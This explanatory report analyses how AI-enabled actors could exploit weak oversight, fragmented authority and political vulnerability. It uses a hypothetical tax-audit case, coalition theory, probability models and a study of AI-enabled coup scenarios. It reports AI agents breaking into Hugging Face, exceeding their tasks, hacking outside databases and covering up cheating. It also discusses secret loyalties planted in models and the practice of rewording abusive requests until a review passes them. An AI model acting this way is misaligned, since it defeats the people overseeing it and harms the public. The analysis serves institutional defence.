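# How Weak Institutions Can Be Exploited by People Using AI

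## Actors, institutional defences and three kinds of weakness

Courts, legislatures, regulators, government agencies, armed forces and the boards of AI companies are institutions that restrain people with power or ambition. They work through human staff, who read files, ask questions and sometimes refuse orders. An AI system can do much of the staff's work for whoever controls it, and it can help an outsider get around the staff altogether. An *AI-enabled actor* is a person, group or AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself, using other software) whose ability to gain or misuse power depends substantially on AI systems.

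### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, the head of a national tax agency controls an AI system that ranks taxpayers for audit. She tells the contractor who maintains it to add membership of certain associations as an input, and says the change will improve fraud detection. Opposition politicians and their donors belong to those associations, and within a month several hundred of them receive audit letters. Every letter cites a real discrepancy, which the system found because it searched their tax returns more thoroughly than anyone else's.

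An institution has to do four things to stop her. Somebody must *notice* the pattern, which can't be seen in any single letter. Somebody must *decide* that it is an abuse and that they are responsible for stopping it. Somebody must *act*, by suspending the system, voiding the audits or opening a prosecution. Those who acted must *withstand retaliation*, since the agency head has friends in government who can dismiss an inspector or cut his budget. The *institutional defence* consists of the people, rules and bodies that do this work.

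This ordering is a way to sort evidence, not a research finding. In real defences, the steps overlap or happen out of order. For example, a court may temporarily suspend the audits before anyone has established what they were, and retaliation may begin while the inspector is still requesting the logs.

### Where each weakness does its damage

*Low oversight* means that nobody independent has the access, skill or duty to see what is going on, so the defence fails because problems go unnoticed. In the tax case, the ranking weights sit on a contractor's server, each auditor sees one file at a time, and the inspector employs nobody who can read the code. Evidence of harm can build up without reaching anyone who could use it. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026), an essay on automated administration, argues that this happened with Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising debts against welfare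 recipients. The scheme presumed each debt correct and left recipients to prove otherwise. According to the essay, the Cabinet was insulated from complaints that would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy, until the scale of the injustice forced a Royal Commission. Such insulation can suit the people it shields, so how much ministers knew, or preferred not to know, is a separate question.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different political regimes, lists oversight and regulatory gaps among six recurring features that enable authoritarian practices. The paper adds that systems with these features are not necessarily accurate or advanced.

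*Fragmented authority* means that responsibility for responding is split among so many bodies that none of them has the power or the duty to respond. In this case, many people may have noticed the problem. The procurement office approved the contract, the data protection authority oversees personal records, and an ombudsman takes individual complaints but cannot review how the agency selects its targets. The defence fails at deciding when each office thinks the matter belongs to another, and at acting when an office reaches a conclusion but cannot order a halt.

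*Political vulnerability* means that somebody can dismiss, defund, sue, threaten or buy off the people who should resist. It damages the last two steps, acting and withstanding retaliation, often before any retaliation occurs. An inspector who expects to lose his post if he suspends the system may leave it running, so there is no retaliation to record. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raises the related possibility that power-seeking people in authority might remove safeguards set up by others once they found them inconvenient.

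The weaknesses make one another worse. A government that cuts the inspectorate's budget in revenge also removes the staff who could have spotted the next abuse, so political vulnerability this year becomes low oversight the year after. Distinguishing the weaknesses is still useful because they need different remedies. Publishing the system's logs, for example, would help an inspector who can't see what the system is doing, but would do little for one who already knows and is afraid to act.

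### Four kinds of actor

An **outside attacker** starts with no lawful access. AI can help him find a flaw in a public body's software or write a convincing message to one of its clerks, but he still needs a flaw to exist or a clerk to be fooled, and he needs the defenders to respond slowly after the break-in. He usually has no power over the defenders, since he cannot dismiss the investigator. He therefore benefits mainly from low oversight and fragmented authority, unless he can bribe or frighten somebody inside.

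An **official** already has what the attacker hopes to gain, a lawful claim to the data and authority over the careers of people who might object. She needs her subordinates to obey and her superiors to tolerate what she does. AI can replace much of that obedience. In the tax case, one new input did the work of dozens of auditors who would otherwise have had to pick the targets by hand, any of whom might have refused or called a newspaper. 80,000 Hours makes the general point that large undertakings have needed large workforces, and somebody had to persuade those workers that the undertaking was at least acceptable. Its example is the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Formal models of cooperation and blocking make this dependence on workers precise.

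An **AI company leader** controls the company's models, sometimes including ones the public has never used. He might be able to give them a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than their apparent users. He still needs a board and senior staff who go along, public bodies that install his systems, and a government that leaves him alone. That last need may be the hardest to meet. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes through a company leader come to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which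 can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figures come from gut estimates and a simple model that also relies on gut estimates, so the reasoning deserves more weight than the percentages. A list of separate actors also hides how they can combine. One of the two largest routes on nonplus's list is a democratic head of government, who has the authority, joining forces with a leading AI company, which has the systems.

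An **AI agent acting without authorisation** starts with whatever permissions its operator gave it, such as passwords, tools or a network connection. It holds no office and cannot sign orders. It depends on computing power that someone else provides and on operators who are not watching closely. The example writers now usually cite is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, by agents that OpenAI was testing. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was writing in his own name in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), takes the incident to show that agents can exceed their assigned tasks and build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither foresaw nor authorised. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay on claims of AI catastrophe, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though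 it accepts that they violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. The dispute over volition matters less for institutional defence than for deciding who should answer for the damage, because an action is unauthorised if nobody entitled to permit it did so, whether or not the agent acted of its own volition.

### Coup, backsliding and capture

A *coup* is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group, by force or the threat of force. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a worldwide list of successful and failed coups, use a more exact definition. They count "illegal and overt attempts" by soldiers or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne (2011) call their rule on perpetrators a middle ground, since some earlier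 scholars counted only the armed forces and others included civilian groups and even mercenaries. They exclude military pressure that stops short of a direct challenge to the chief executive. For example, they don't count the military pressure that forced out the cabinet of Argentina's President Frondizi in 1959, because Frondizi stayed in office.

These rules limit how well past coups can be used to estimate AI risk. An outside attacker or a company leader who holds no state office cannot commit a coup in this sense without allies inside the state. The rules also exclude what political scientists call a self-coup, in which a sitting president shuts down the legislature and governs by decree, even though nonplus thinks a head of government is the most dangerous actor.

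*Backsliding* is the step-by-step removal of checks on power by an elected government, often by lawful means. The audits in the tax case may be backsliding, though not a coup since nobody has seized power, if they belong to a series that includes a friendly appointment to the electoral commission one year and a new law on foreign funding the next. Each step will look defensible on its own. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, cites scores from the V-Dem project, which rates how democratic countries are, to show how common backsliding has become. According to those scores, the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person in the world had fallen by 2024 to what it was in 1985. The scores describe the conditions that AI systems enter, but don't measure how much AI contributed to them.

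*Capture* occurs when an actor that an institution exists to constrain controls the institution's decisions. Social Europe's opinion article *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that market power over AI can turn into power to set rules as banks, hospitals, schools and public administrations come to run on a few firms' models. This dependence makes capture easier, but it is arguably not yet capture. For example, a regulator that still fines the firm that supplies its software has kept its independence.

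### Extreme power concentration

Most abuses of a weak institution fall far short of extreme AI-driven power concentration, the outcome that worries AI researchers most. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define it by three parts, all of which must be present.

The first is *acquisition*, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. This can happen gradually, as one laboratory or country pulls ahead, or all at once, if someone hacks AI systems, gives them particular loyalties or takes control of them by force. The second is *disempowerment*, in which the actor uses that power to take away most people's ability to secure what they want. The third is *entrenchment*, in which the new order sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead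 and Hobbs include the loss of the ruling coalition among the mechanisms of entrenchment. Heads of state have had to keep generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials on their side, and company leaders have had to keep boards and executives on theirs. Loyal AI systems could let leaders do without these people.

The tax case involves some acquisition and real harm to a few hundred people, but it doesn't disempower a majority, and the next government could undo it. Even a successful coup may not meet the definition. As 80,000 Hours observes, no single institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seizes one may still be far from controlling the rest. Entrenchment also explains why *resilience*, an institution's ability to prevent an abuse, limit its damage and reverse it, has to include reversal. An institution that fails to prevent an abuse but can still undo it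 has lost much less than one that can't.

### Fragmented authority and divided power

Many constitutions split power on purpose, so not every split is a weakness. Dean Ball takes his title from James Madison, who doubted that "parchment barriers", meaning written limits alone, would restrain power. On Ball's account, the American founders wanted centres of power strong enough to check one another, rather than a single centre or the most radical decentralisation they could imagine. A LessWrong post, *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, applies the idea to coups. Autocrats protect themselves by counterbalancing, or setting one armed force against another, while democracies rely more on legitimacy, professional norms and veto points spread among many people.

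How well separate bodies protect the public depends more on what each can block than on how many there are. Suppose that a court can annul the tax audits, the legislature can withhold the agency's money, and the inspector can publish his findings, each without asking the others. The agency head then has to defeat all three. Suppose instead that the inspector can suspend the system only if the finance ministry, the data protection authority and a cabinet committee all agree. There are just as many bodies, but they can now veto the response to an abuse, so the agency head needs to win over only one of them. Many arrangements do a little of both. Requiring two offices to approve any suspension slows the response to an abuse, but it also stops a corrupt inspector from switching off a system that works as it should.

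Divided power also protects less when someone can seize control without many people's cooperation. The same LessWrong post points out that the mechanisms that protect democracies from coups all assume this cooperation is necessary. A colonel's ability to block orders, for example, is a weaker safeguard if the orders no longer pass through him.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Formal theory can show what follows if, for example, a ruler needs fewer helpers than before, but not whether this is true in any actual ministry.

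Scenarios such as the published coup scenarios set out steps that others can test, but a coherent scenario may still be unlikely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of proposed routes to catastrophe, sets a useful standard for them. Showing that influence becomes concentrated is not enough to establish catastrophe. A scenario must also explain how that influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

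Institutional defences have held under pressure in some historical cases and failed in others, but almost none of these cases involved AI, and counts of them vary by source. The Cline Center, whose dataset separates realised coups from unrealised attempts and conspiracies, added 67 events in a single update, 47 of them from examining another team's list.

Experiments can isolate one cause under controlled conditions, but they usually test how models behave, and seldom how institutions do. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 language models on power-shifting requests and found that they refused 23.6% of requests for help with a power grab, the highest refusal rate for any type of request in the test. Models that often refused one type of request also tended to refuse the others, including harmless control requests, so a high refusal rate may partly reflect general caution. Refusal rates also don't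 show whether an inspector would have noticed what the models did when they complied.

Recorded cases prove that a kind of abuse is possible and often show how it is done. Comparing them can reveal features that recur across countries, though recurrence does not prove that those features caused the abuse. Recorded cases are a poor guide to how often abuse happens, because abuse is recorded only if somebody notices it, which may never happen where oversight is weak.

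## Theory: who must cooperate, who can block, and what automation changes

An order has no effect until other people carry it out. In the tax case, the agency head still needed a contractor to change the software and superiors to let the change stand, but she no longer needed the dozens of auditors who would once have picked the targets. Two older lines of theory help show how much this matters. Political scientists have modelled how rulers depend on their subordinates, and economists have modelled how well a group protects itself when each member guards one part.

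### The people a ruler depends on

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow set out *selectorate theory* in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office, and the *minimum winning coalition* is the smallest group that could do so. This minimum may be a dozen officers in a military junta, while in a large democracy it is millions of voters.

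A leader with a small coalition tends to hand out private rewards, while one with a large coalition has to provide things that benefit nearly everyone. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on keeping support. Split among 1,000 people, it gives each $1 million. Split among 10 million, it gives each $100, and he would probably win more support by building hospitals. A leader can also buy loyalty for less when supporters are easy to replace. A colonel has good reason to stay with his current leader if he knows that a rival could pick from hundreds of other colonels.

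A tax auditor isn't normally in a ruler's winning coalition, because he supplies labour rather than political support. Automation replaces labour first, and it shrinks the coalition only where a supporter's value came from the people he commanded. A police chief, for example, matters to a ruler because 10,000 officers obey him, and he matters less once cameras and software do most of their work.

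A forum essay, *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, extends this reasoning to whole populations. Industrial economies and mass armies gave ordinary citizens unusual leverage because they could strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight. According to the essay, AI could weaken that leverage by making surveillance cheap, making production less dependent on workers, and giving rulers autonomous weapons. The essay describes the weapons as the most speculative of the three, since even an autonomous army needs maintenance and supplies. It also acknowledges that scholars have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy, which leaves it unclear how much of democracy would be lost if citizens lost this leverage. The argument has no formal model, so it can't be used to estimate how much labour a state would have to replace before citizens' refusal to cooperate stopped mattering.

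Armed forces strong enough to protect a ruler from his enemies are also strong enough to overthrow him, which political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. They usually conclude that a ruler who faces a serious threat has to accept a higher risk of a coup. McMahon and Slantchev disputed this in 2015 with a model in which officers who overthrow the ruler also inherit his enemy, so a severe threat makes his job less worth taking and keeps them loyal. In their model, the risk of a coup comes from uncertainty about the threat. A ruler may build a large army against an enemy that his officers privately think is weak, and they then have less reason to stay loyal than he supposes.

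Autonomous weapons would change who the guards are. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", meaning that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The guardianship dilemma would still apply to them, but McMahon and Slantchev's reason for optimism might not, because a technician who sells control of the drones to a rival doesn't have to take office or fight the ruler's enemies himself.

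Rulers have a similar problem with able civilians. Egorov and Sonin (2011) modelled it as a dictator's choice of vizier. A competent vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed, and therefore when he would gain from betraying the dictator, so weak dictators prefer mediocre viziers. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky 2026) describes the result of this *loyalty-competence trade-off* as a state that governs badly and can't handle crises. The trade-off also gives the public some accidental protection, since incompetent loyalists make mistakes that journalists and courts notice. AI systems that were both capable and obedient would remove that protection.

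### An order that needs twenty officials

An unlawful order can become much more likely to succeed when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose that an order needs 20 officials, that each has a 10% chance of refusing or leaking, and that one refusal or leak is enough to stop it. If the officials decide independently, the order succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If software that always obeys replaces 15 of the officials, only five people can still refuse or leak, and the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

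The software may not always obey. If all 15 posts run on one AI model that refuses half of such orders, the order succeeds about 30% of the time, which is still much worse for the public than having humans in all 20 posts. Together, the 15 officials would have stopped the order 79% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79), so the model would have to refuse the same share of such orders to be as strong a safeguard.

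Even 79% may not be enough, because the person giving the order can ask again. If a model refuses at random half the time, at least one of ten attempts will get past it 99.9% of the time, and the order's chance of success goes back up to 59%. Asking an official ten times is riskier, since he may call a newspaper after the first request. Repeated attempts stop helping if the model refuses the order however it is worded, or if each refusal is reported straight to an inspector.

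These figures assume that the humans decide independently, which real officials rarely do, because they belong to the same parties, read the same news and fear the same minister. Suppose that in half the cases the political climate is so intimidating that nobody refuses, and in the other half each official refuses with probability 20%. The average refusal rate is still 10%, but the all-human order now succeeds 51% of the time instead of 12%. If all 20 officials always made the same choice, it would succeed 90% of the time. For a given average rate, this kind of correlation helps the person giving the order, because more of the refusals fall in the same cases, where one would be enough to block the order.

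Correlated decisions help the defenders, however, when a ruler can replace a few objectors and only a mass refusal will stop him. If stopping him takes ten refusals from the 20 officials, and each has a 10% chance of refusing, officials who decide independently will stop fewer than one in 100,000 orders, while officials who always act together will stop one in ten. Public signals, such as a court ruling or the South Korean parliament's 2024 vote against martial law, matter partly because they can give scattered doubters a common moment to refuse. Software that has replaced officials adds nothing to a mass refusal unless someone has designed it to respond to such signals.

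### Watching subordinates, or doing without them

The political scientist Gunitsky and the security researcher Bruce Schneier argue that AI gives autocrats two ways to avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence. They can use it to watch able subordinates closely enough to employ them safely, or to replace them.

Gunitsky's example of watching is China's Zero Trust, a system for detecting corruption. It flagged 8,700 officials on suspicion of embezzlement or nepotism by comparing records in over 150 government databases. Such software can detect changes in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have their own interests. Local governments began to roll the system back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. Gunitsky thinks this was probably because it worked too well. If he is right, the state could detect corrupt officials better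 but still needed them to run local governments. However, the number of officials flagged doesn't show how accurate the system was, and a high rate of false accusations would also have made it unpopular.

Accuracy is a general problem for this strategy. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, points out that any predictive system needs a threshold for deciding whom to flag. A low threshold gets innocent people punished and causes a backlash, while a high one misses real threats, and the article describes Chinese authorities as swinging between the two. For example, if 1,000 of a country's 100,000 officials were disloyal, a system that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the loyal ones would flag 950 disloyal officials and 4,950 loyal ones. About 84% of the people it flagged would be loyal, so a ruler who purged them all might make more enemies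 than he removed.

He also needs somebody to carry out the purge. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) makes the general objection that surveillance still leaves enforcement to henchmen, who can shirk, defect or disobey.

Replacing people avoids this objection where a machine can do the whole job. Schneier and Gunitsky recount in *Essays* (Schneier, 2026) how Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran on to the set of the evening news in March 2022 with a sign against the war. Two years later Margarita Simonyan, head of the Russian network RT, said that a growing number of its presenters were not real people. AI-generated presenters can't protest in this way. But reading the news is easy to automate, and the larger examples are still plans. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of federal government operations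 within two years.

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that replacing people with automated systems frees a ruler from depending on people. Engineers have to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler can't judge their work. Gunitsky calls these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that came to install and depose emperors. They decide which threats an alert system reports and in what form. An engineer who had made a deal with a challenger could delay warnings by a few hours, and the ruler might mistake the delay for a technical fault. The Kremlin seems to recognise this dependence. When IT specialists began to leave Russia in 2022, it offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages.

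Selectorate theory helps to explain the generosity. A ruler who needs only a few people can buy their loyalty cheaply if thousands of others could replace them, but those few can demand much more if almost nobody else can do the work. Many rulers will also have to rent their AI systems from abroad, which makes them dependent on the supplier and its government. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order.

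The praetorian argument is mainly about the ruler's safety, not the public's. Engineers who could overthrow him may prefer to help him in return for money and exemptions. They protect the public only if some of them will refuse an abusive order, and in the calculation above they are the five people left after automation. The ruler's problem also shrinks to a few engineers only if automation is nearly complete. A tax agency can automate choosing whom to audit long before it can automate seizing somebody's house.

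### When dividing authority protects and when it exposes

In the example of the 20 officials, any one could stop the order. A single public body often lacks that power, and whether dividing authority among several bodies helps depends on how their powers combine.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the two extreme cases in 1983. In *weakest-link* protection, everyone's safety depends on the worst contributor. If each landowner on a low island builds his own stretch of sea wall, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. In *best-shot* protection, safety depends only on the best contributor. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves the city. Hal Varian later applied both cases to the reliability of computer systems.

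Suppose ten agencies hold copies of the same citizen database, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping intruders out this year. A breach at any one of them exposes the data. The chance that all ten keep intruders out is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the data is much less safe than if only one agency held it. To match a single agency's 95%, each of the ten would need a 99.5% chance of keeping intruders out.

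Suppose that ten bodies can each block an abusive order on their own, and that each has only a 10% chance of doing so. The order gets past all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so they block it 65% of the time, which protects the public better than a single body that blocks half of such orders.

More generally, if each of *n* bodies works with probability *p*, the chance that all of them work is *pⁿ* and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. As *n* grows, the first falls and the second rises. Each extra body therefore makes abuse more likely to succeed if the abuser needs only one of them to fail, and less likely if the abuser needs all of them to fail. Many institutions lie between these extremes because several bodies, but not all, must agree on a response. The table gives the chance that ten bodies stop an abuse, depending on how many of them must act.

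| Bodies that must act, out of ten | Each acts with probability 10% | Each acts with probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 62% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 0.1% |

Within each column, the bodies are equally brave and competent in every row. Only the rule for combining their decisions changes, and with 50% bodies, changing it takes the public from near-certain protection to almost none. Fragmented authority corresponds to the lower rows.

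Giving every body its own veto has drawbacks too. If each of ten bodies wrongly blocks 2% of lawful decisions, together they block 18%, and voters will be willing to let a government that can't get lawful work done abolish the vetoes. Bodies may also make less effort when they know that others are watching. Hirshleifer and Varian studied how much effort people choose to make, and in best-shot protection each person has a reason to leave the work to someone else. If ten bodies that would each have blocked 10% of abuses let their rate fall to 1%, together they will block about 10%, the same as one attentive body.

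If all ten agencies run the same software, they will tend to be breached together or not at all. That raises the chance that none is breached from 60% towards 95%, but an intruder who does get in can take all ten. Sharing technology has no such benefit for blockers. Ten inspectorates that rely on the same AI model to spot abuse may all miss the same cases, and their chance of blocking would then fall from 65% towards the 10% that one of them would have alone.

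### Peterson's model of an inherited system

In the analysis so far, each order has had one chance to succeed, but an official with time and access can make many attempts and learn from each. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what happens when a government adopts AI in good faith and an autocrat then takes office.

An agency can't defend a decision in court by saying that a language model gave it a high score. It needs a *compliance layer*, meaning the thresholds, checks and records that make an AI system's administrative decisions reviewable. Peterson argues that this layer makes crude abuse easier to catch, but that a later government can also learn from it which abuses will escape detection.

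The model has three stages. First, legislatures and organisations set safeguards that are slow to change, such as independent review staff. Institutions then adopt AI-assisted procedures under pressure to cut costs and delays. They choose the *scale* (the share of official decisions that go through the system) and the *codification* (how standardised and repeatable the review is). Finally, a successor, who may be a democrat or an autocrat, takes over these safeguards and procedures. Peterson's failure probabilities apply to the case where the successor is an autocrat.

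The model classes actions as clearly permissible, clearly impermissible or ambiguous. Auditing people who have undeclared income is clearly permissible, while auditing people because they support the opposition is clearly impermissible. Using membership of certain associations as a sign of fraud is arguably ambiguous, since an official could probably find some statistic to justify it. The review procedure must give every action either a *pass*, which lets it go ahead, or a *flag*, which means it is delayed, revised or blocked. Neither is a ruling on whether the action is legal. Peterson calls the boundary between passed and flagged actions the *alignment surface*, though he doesn't mean alignment in the usual AI-safety sense.

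An autocrat can attack this system in two ways. He can break the rules openly and hope nobody stops him, which Peterson calls *overt abuse*. Or he can stay inside the ambiguous class, submit an action, see whether the review flags it, and revise it until it passes, which Peterson calls *within-form erosion*. In the tax case, if the review flags the association list, the agency head might try postcodes, then the size of charitable donations, until she finds a combination that passes and selects mostly the same people.

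Her chance of success depends on how many attempts she gets. Let *a* be the chance that one version passes review and does real political damage, and *b* the chance that it then survives long enough to matter before a court or inspector reverses it. If she can try *m* versions at each of *n* decision points, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *ab*)*ᵐⁿ*. This is weakest-link protection again, because the defence must hold against every attempt.

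To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *a* is 1% and *b* is 50%. Each attempt then has a 1 in 200 chance of working. With 20 versions at each of ten decision points, she has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Peterson's three kinds of safeguard each change a different part of this calculation. Limiting how many versions an official can submit reduces *m*, and cutting *m* from 20 to five lowers her chance to 22%. Separating the people who test a policy from those who put it into effect reduces *a*, because test results become harder to turn into a working policy. Faster courts and appeals reduce *b*, and halving *b* alone lowers her chance to 39%. Halving *b* and cutting *m* to five lowers it to 12%.

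### Thresholds and the limits of codification

Peterson uses a simpler formula for most of his results, in which the chance of within-form success is 1 − exp(−*μ*), where *μ* = *μ*₀ + *η* × scale × codification. *μ*₀ is the risk that would exist without the standardised system, and *η* is larger when the safeguards are weaker. The formula multiplies scale by codification because more decision points give the autocrat more places to experiment, and stable criteria let him reuse what he learns.

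The formula gives an *exploitation threshold*, the value of *μ* above which the probability of within-form success exceeds a level *p* chosen as worrying. The threshold is −ln(1 − *p*), or 0.288 when *p* is 25%. With the invented values *μ*₀ = 0.05 and *η* = 1, and with codification at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the system reaches the threshold when 48% of official decisions go through it. At full codification, it does so at 24%. Safeguards that halve *η* would raise the 48% to 95%.

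The analyst chooses what probability counts as worrying, so this threshold isn't a natural tipping point. In the simpler formula, if codification stays fixed, each extra step in scale adds less risk than the one before. The danger therefore need not rise sharply as AI spreads, although Peterson writes that it does. The risk can accelerate if codification grows along with scale, or if the autocrat needs several successful moves instead of one, as in a variant in Peterson's appendix.

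An agency probably has to codify more of its decision-making as it automates more cases, because human reviewers are scarce. Suppose its staff can check 10% of its cases by hand. They can review half of the AI system's output if it handles 20% of the cases, but only one in eight if it handles 80%, and the agency then has to write firmer rules for the rest.

More codification can first lower the total risk and then raise it. Early rules and records make open violations much easier to catch. Later ones help less with this, because open violations are already hard to get away with, but they continue to make the boundary easier to learn. Further codification does harm once it adds more within-form risk than it removes overt risk. The table shows this with the same invented values. It assumes that half of all decisions go through the system and that the chance of successful overt abuse is 0.6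 × exp(−3 × codification), which starts at 60%. Total failure means that at least one of the two routes succeeds.

| Codification | Overt abuse succeeds | Within-form erosion succeeds | Total failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.25 | 28% | 16% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 36% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 35% | 39% |
| 1 | 3% | 42% | 44% |

The risk is lowest when codification is near 0.48. Full codification is riskier, but still much safer than none, so the result doesn't support informal government. The lowest-risk level also depends heavily on the share of decisions that go through the system. If only a tenth did, that level would be 0.97, and almost any increase in codification would reduce the risk.

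### Why later governments only partly repair the system

Pressure to modernise can push a government past the threshold while its safeguards stay the same. Software brings savings quickly, but setting up independent reviewers takes years because it requires statutes, budgets and recruitment. When the pressure ends, a democratic government inherits a system that other services now depend on.

Peterson shows that such a government may sensibly stop repairing the system before it is safe. Suppose it must separate ten linked workflows to get back below the threshold. Separating the first costs 1 unit and prevents 10 units of expected harm. Each later one costs 1 unit more, because it is more entangled, and prevents 1 unit less, because the government separates the most harmful links first. The fifth costs 5 and prevents 6, so it is worth doing. The sixth costs 6 and prevents only 5, so the government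 stops after five, still above the threshold.

That conclusion holds only if the first repair is worth making and the repairs that would bring the system below the threshold are not. Peterson also assumes that the government can't easily reduce the number of decisions that go through the system. A cabinet that stopped using AI in tax audits and accepted slower audits would escape the problem.

### Testing the assumptions

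Peterson's warning about codification depends most on what happens to the ambiguous cases. Clearer rules may settle some of them, leaving an autocrat less to exploit, and Peterson adds a term for this in an appendix. If full codification removed 60% of the exploitable ambiguity in the illustration, and partial codification removed a proportionate share, total failure would keep falling as codification increased, from 62% to 24%, and the reversal would disappear. The warning therefore applies best where law can't settle the question, as with vague powers over "public order" or "national security", and much less to whether a taxpayer filed on time.

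The reversal also depends on records and standardisation arriving together. When Peterson separates them, better records for overseers always lower the risk, and more predictable review for insiders always raises it. In the illustration, full records with standardisation of only 0.25 would give a total failure of 19%, well below the previous best of 36%. This combination would leave more uncertain cases for human staff, because review is less standardised. The result still suggests that a government worried about a future autocrat should spend on reviewers before spending more on uniform rules.

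The model adds the two routes together as if an autocrat could try both. If he instead chose the more promising one, the total risk in the table would be the larger of the two middle columns, which still falls from 60% to 26% and then rises to 42%. The routes may also reinforce each other. An autocrat who has used lawful appointments to fill the courts will find it easier to break the law openly, and in that case the model understates the danger.

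Peterson also treats decision points as separate, though he recognises that in practice they may share models, training data and checks. A wording that gets a bad policy past one agency's review could then work at others. This need not raise the chance that the autocrat finds at least one opening, because a wording that fails at one agency is also likely to fail at the others. But an autocrat who finds one that works can reuse it across the whole administration, which is worse if lasting damage requires many successes.

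The formulas mostly leave out human resistance. Peterson discusses whistleblowers, leaks and officials who refuse, and argues that AI makes abuse depend less on particular people and more on procedure. But his simpler formula keeps the baseline risk *μ*₀ constant as scale increases. If automation also removes people who would have refused, as in the 20-official example, the risk rises with scale faster than the formula implies. Automating the posts of corrupt officials would remove them too, which would lower the risk.

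Finally, the model assumes that insiders learn the boundary faster than overseers do. Whether they do depends on who has access to the system, which a legislature could change. An inspector who sees only final decisions cannot test the system, but one who could run it himself might submit thousands of test cases and find the same openings as the agency head, perhaps before she took office.

### Design implications and possible tests

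Based on the model, Peterson recommends limiting how many versions of a policy an official can put through review, keeping the people who evaluate a policy independent of those who apply it, and making remedies fast. Measures aimed only at open lawbreaking lose their value once within-form erosion is likely. In the illustration, at full codification, eliminating overt abuse would lower total failure only from 44% to 42%, while safeguards that halved *η* would lower it to about 28%. Peterson expects the danger to be weaker where AI only gives advice, or where officials see little of the review's feedback.

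These safeguards have drawbacks that the model mostly leaves out. A limit on resubmissions would also slow an honest official trying to fix a badly drafted policy, and a fast court can quickly rule in an autocrat's favour if he has appointed its judges. Separation works only if the evaluators answer to somebody the executive can't dismiss. Political vulnerability can therefore undo each of the three safeguards.

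Peterson estimates none of his parameters from data, but he makes testable predictions. After a change of government, contested actions that still pass procedural review should be more common in agencies where AI systems cover more decisions and use more reusable criteria. The difference should be largest where officials get quick feedback from review. Expansions that began in a crisis should shrink only partly afterwards. Internal records might also show officials repeatedly rewording a proposal until it passed.

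Governments publish too little to test most of this. The US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, which Schneier and Nathan Sanders report was 70% more than in the final year of the Biden administration. The increase confirms that adoption is growing fast, but an unused chatbot and a system that decides thousands of benefit claims each count as one entry. Testing would require data on how many decisions each system handles, how often officials resubmit what it flags, and how long people wait for a remedy.

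## Scenarios of takeover and how their steps can be tested

Peterson's model describes how an autocrat could misuse a system he inherits, but not how anyone would use AI to take power in the first place. Published scenarios try to describe this. The most detailed are in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country, even an established democracy. A scenario can't show that this will happen, but readers can check some of its steps against evidence.

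### The capabilities assumed

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument concerns AI that doesn't exist yet. They assume systems that outperform the best human experts at the work that matters for taking power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and that can control robots that replace soldiers. If these systems used computation as efficiently as a human brain does, an AI company in 2030 could probably run millions or billions of copies, and each might do a month's thinking in a day.

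Forethought acknowledges wide disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive. It relies on the weaker claim that many researchers and industry leaders in 2025 thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The argument also doesn't assume a single dominant AI company, although a monopoly would make a coup more likely.

### Three risk factors

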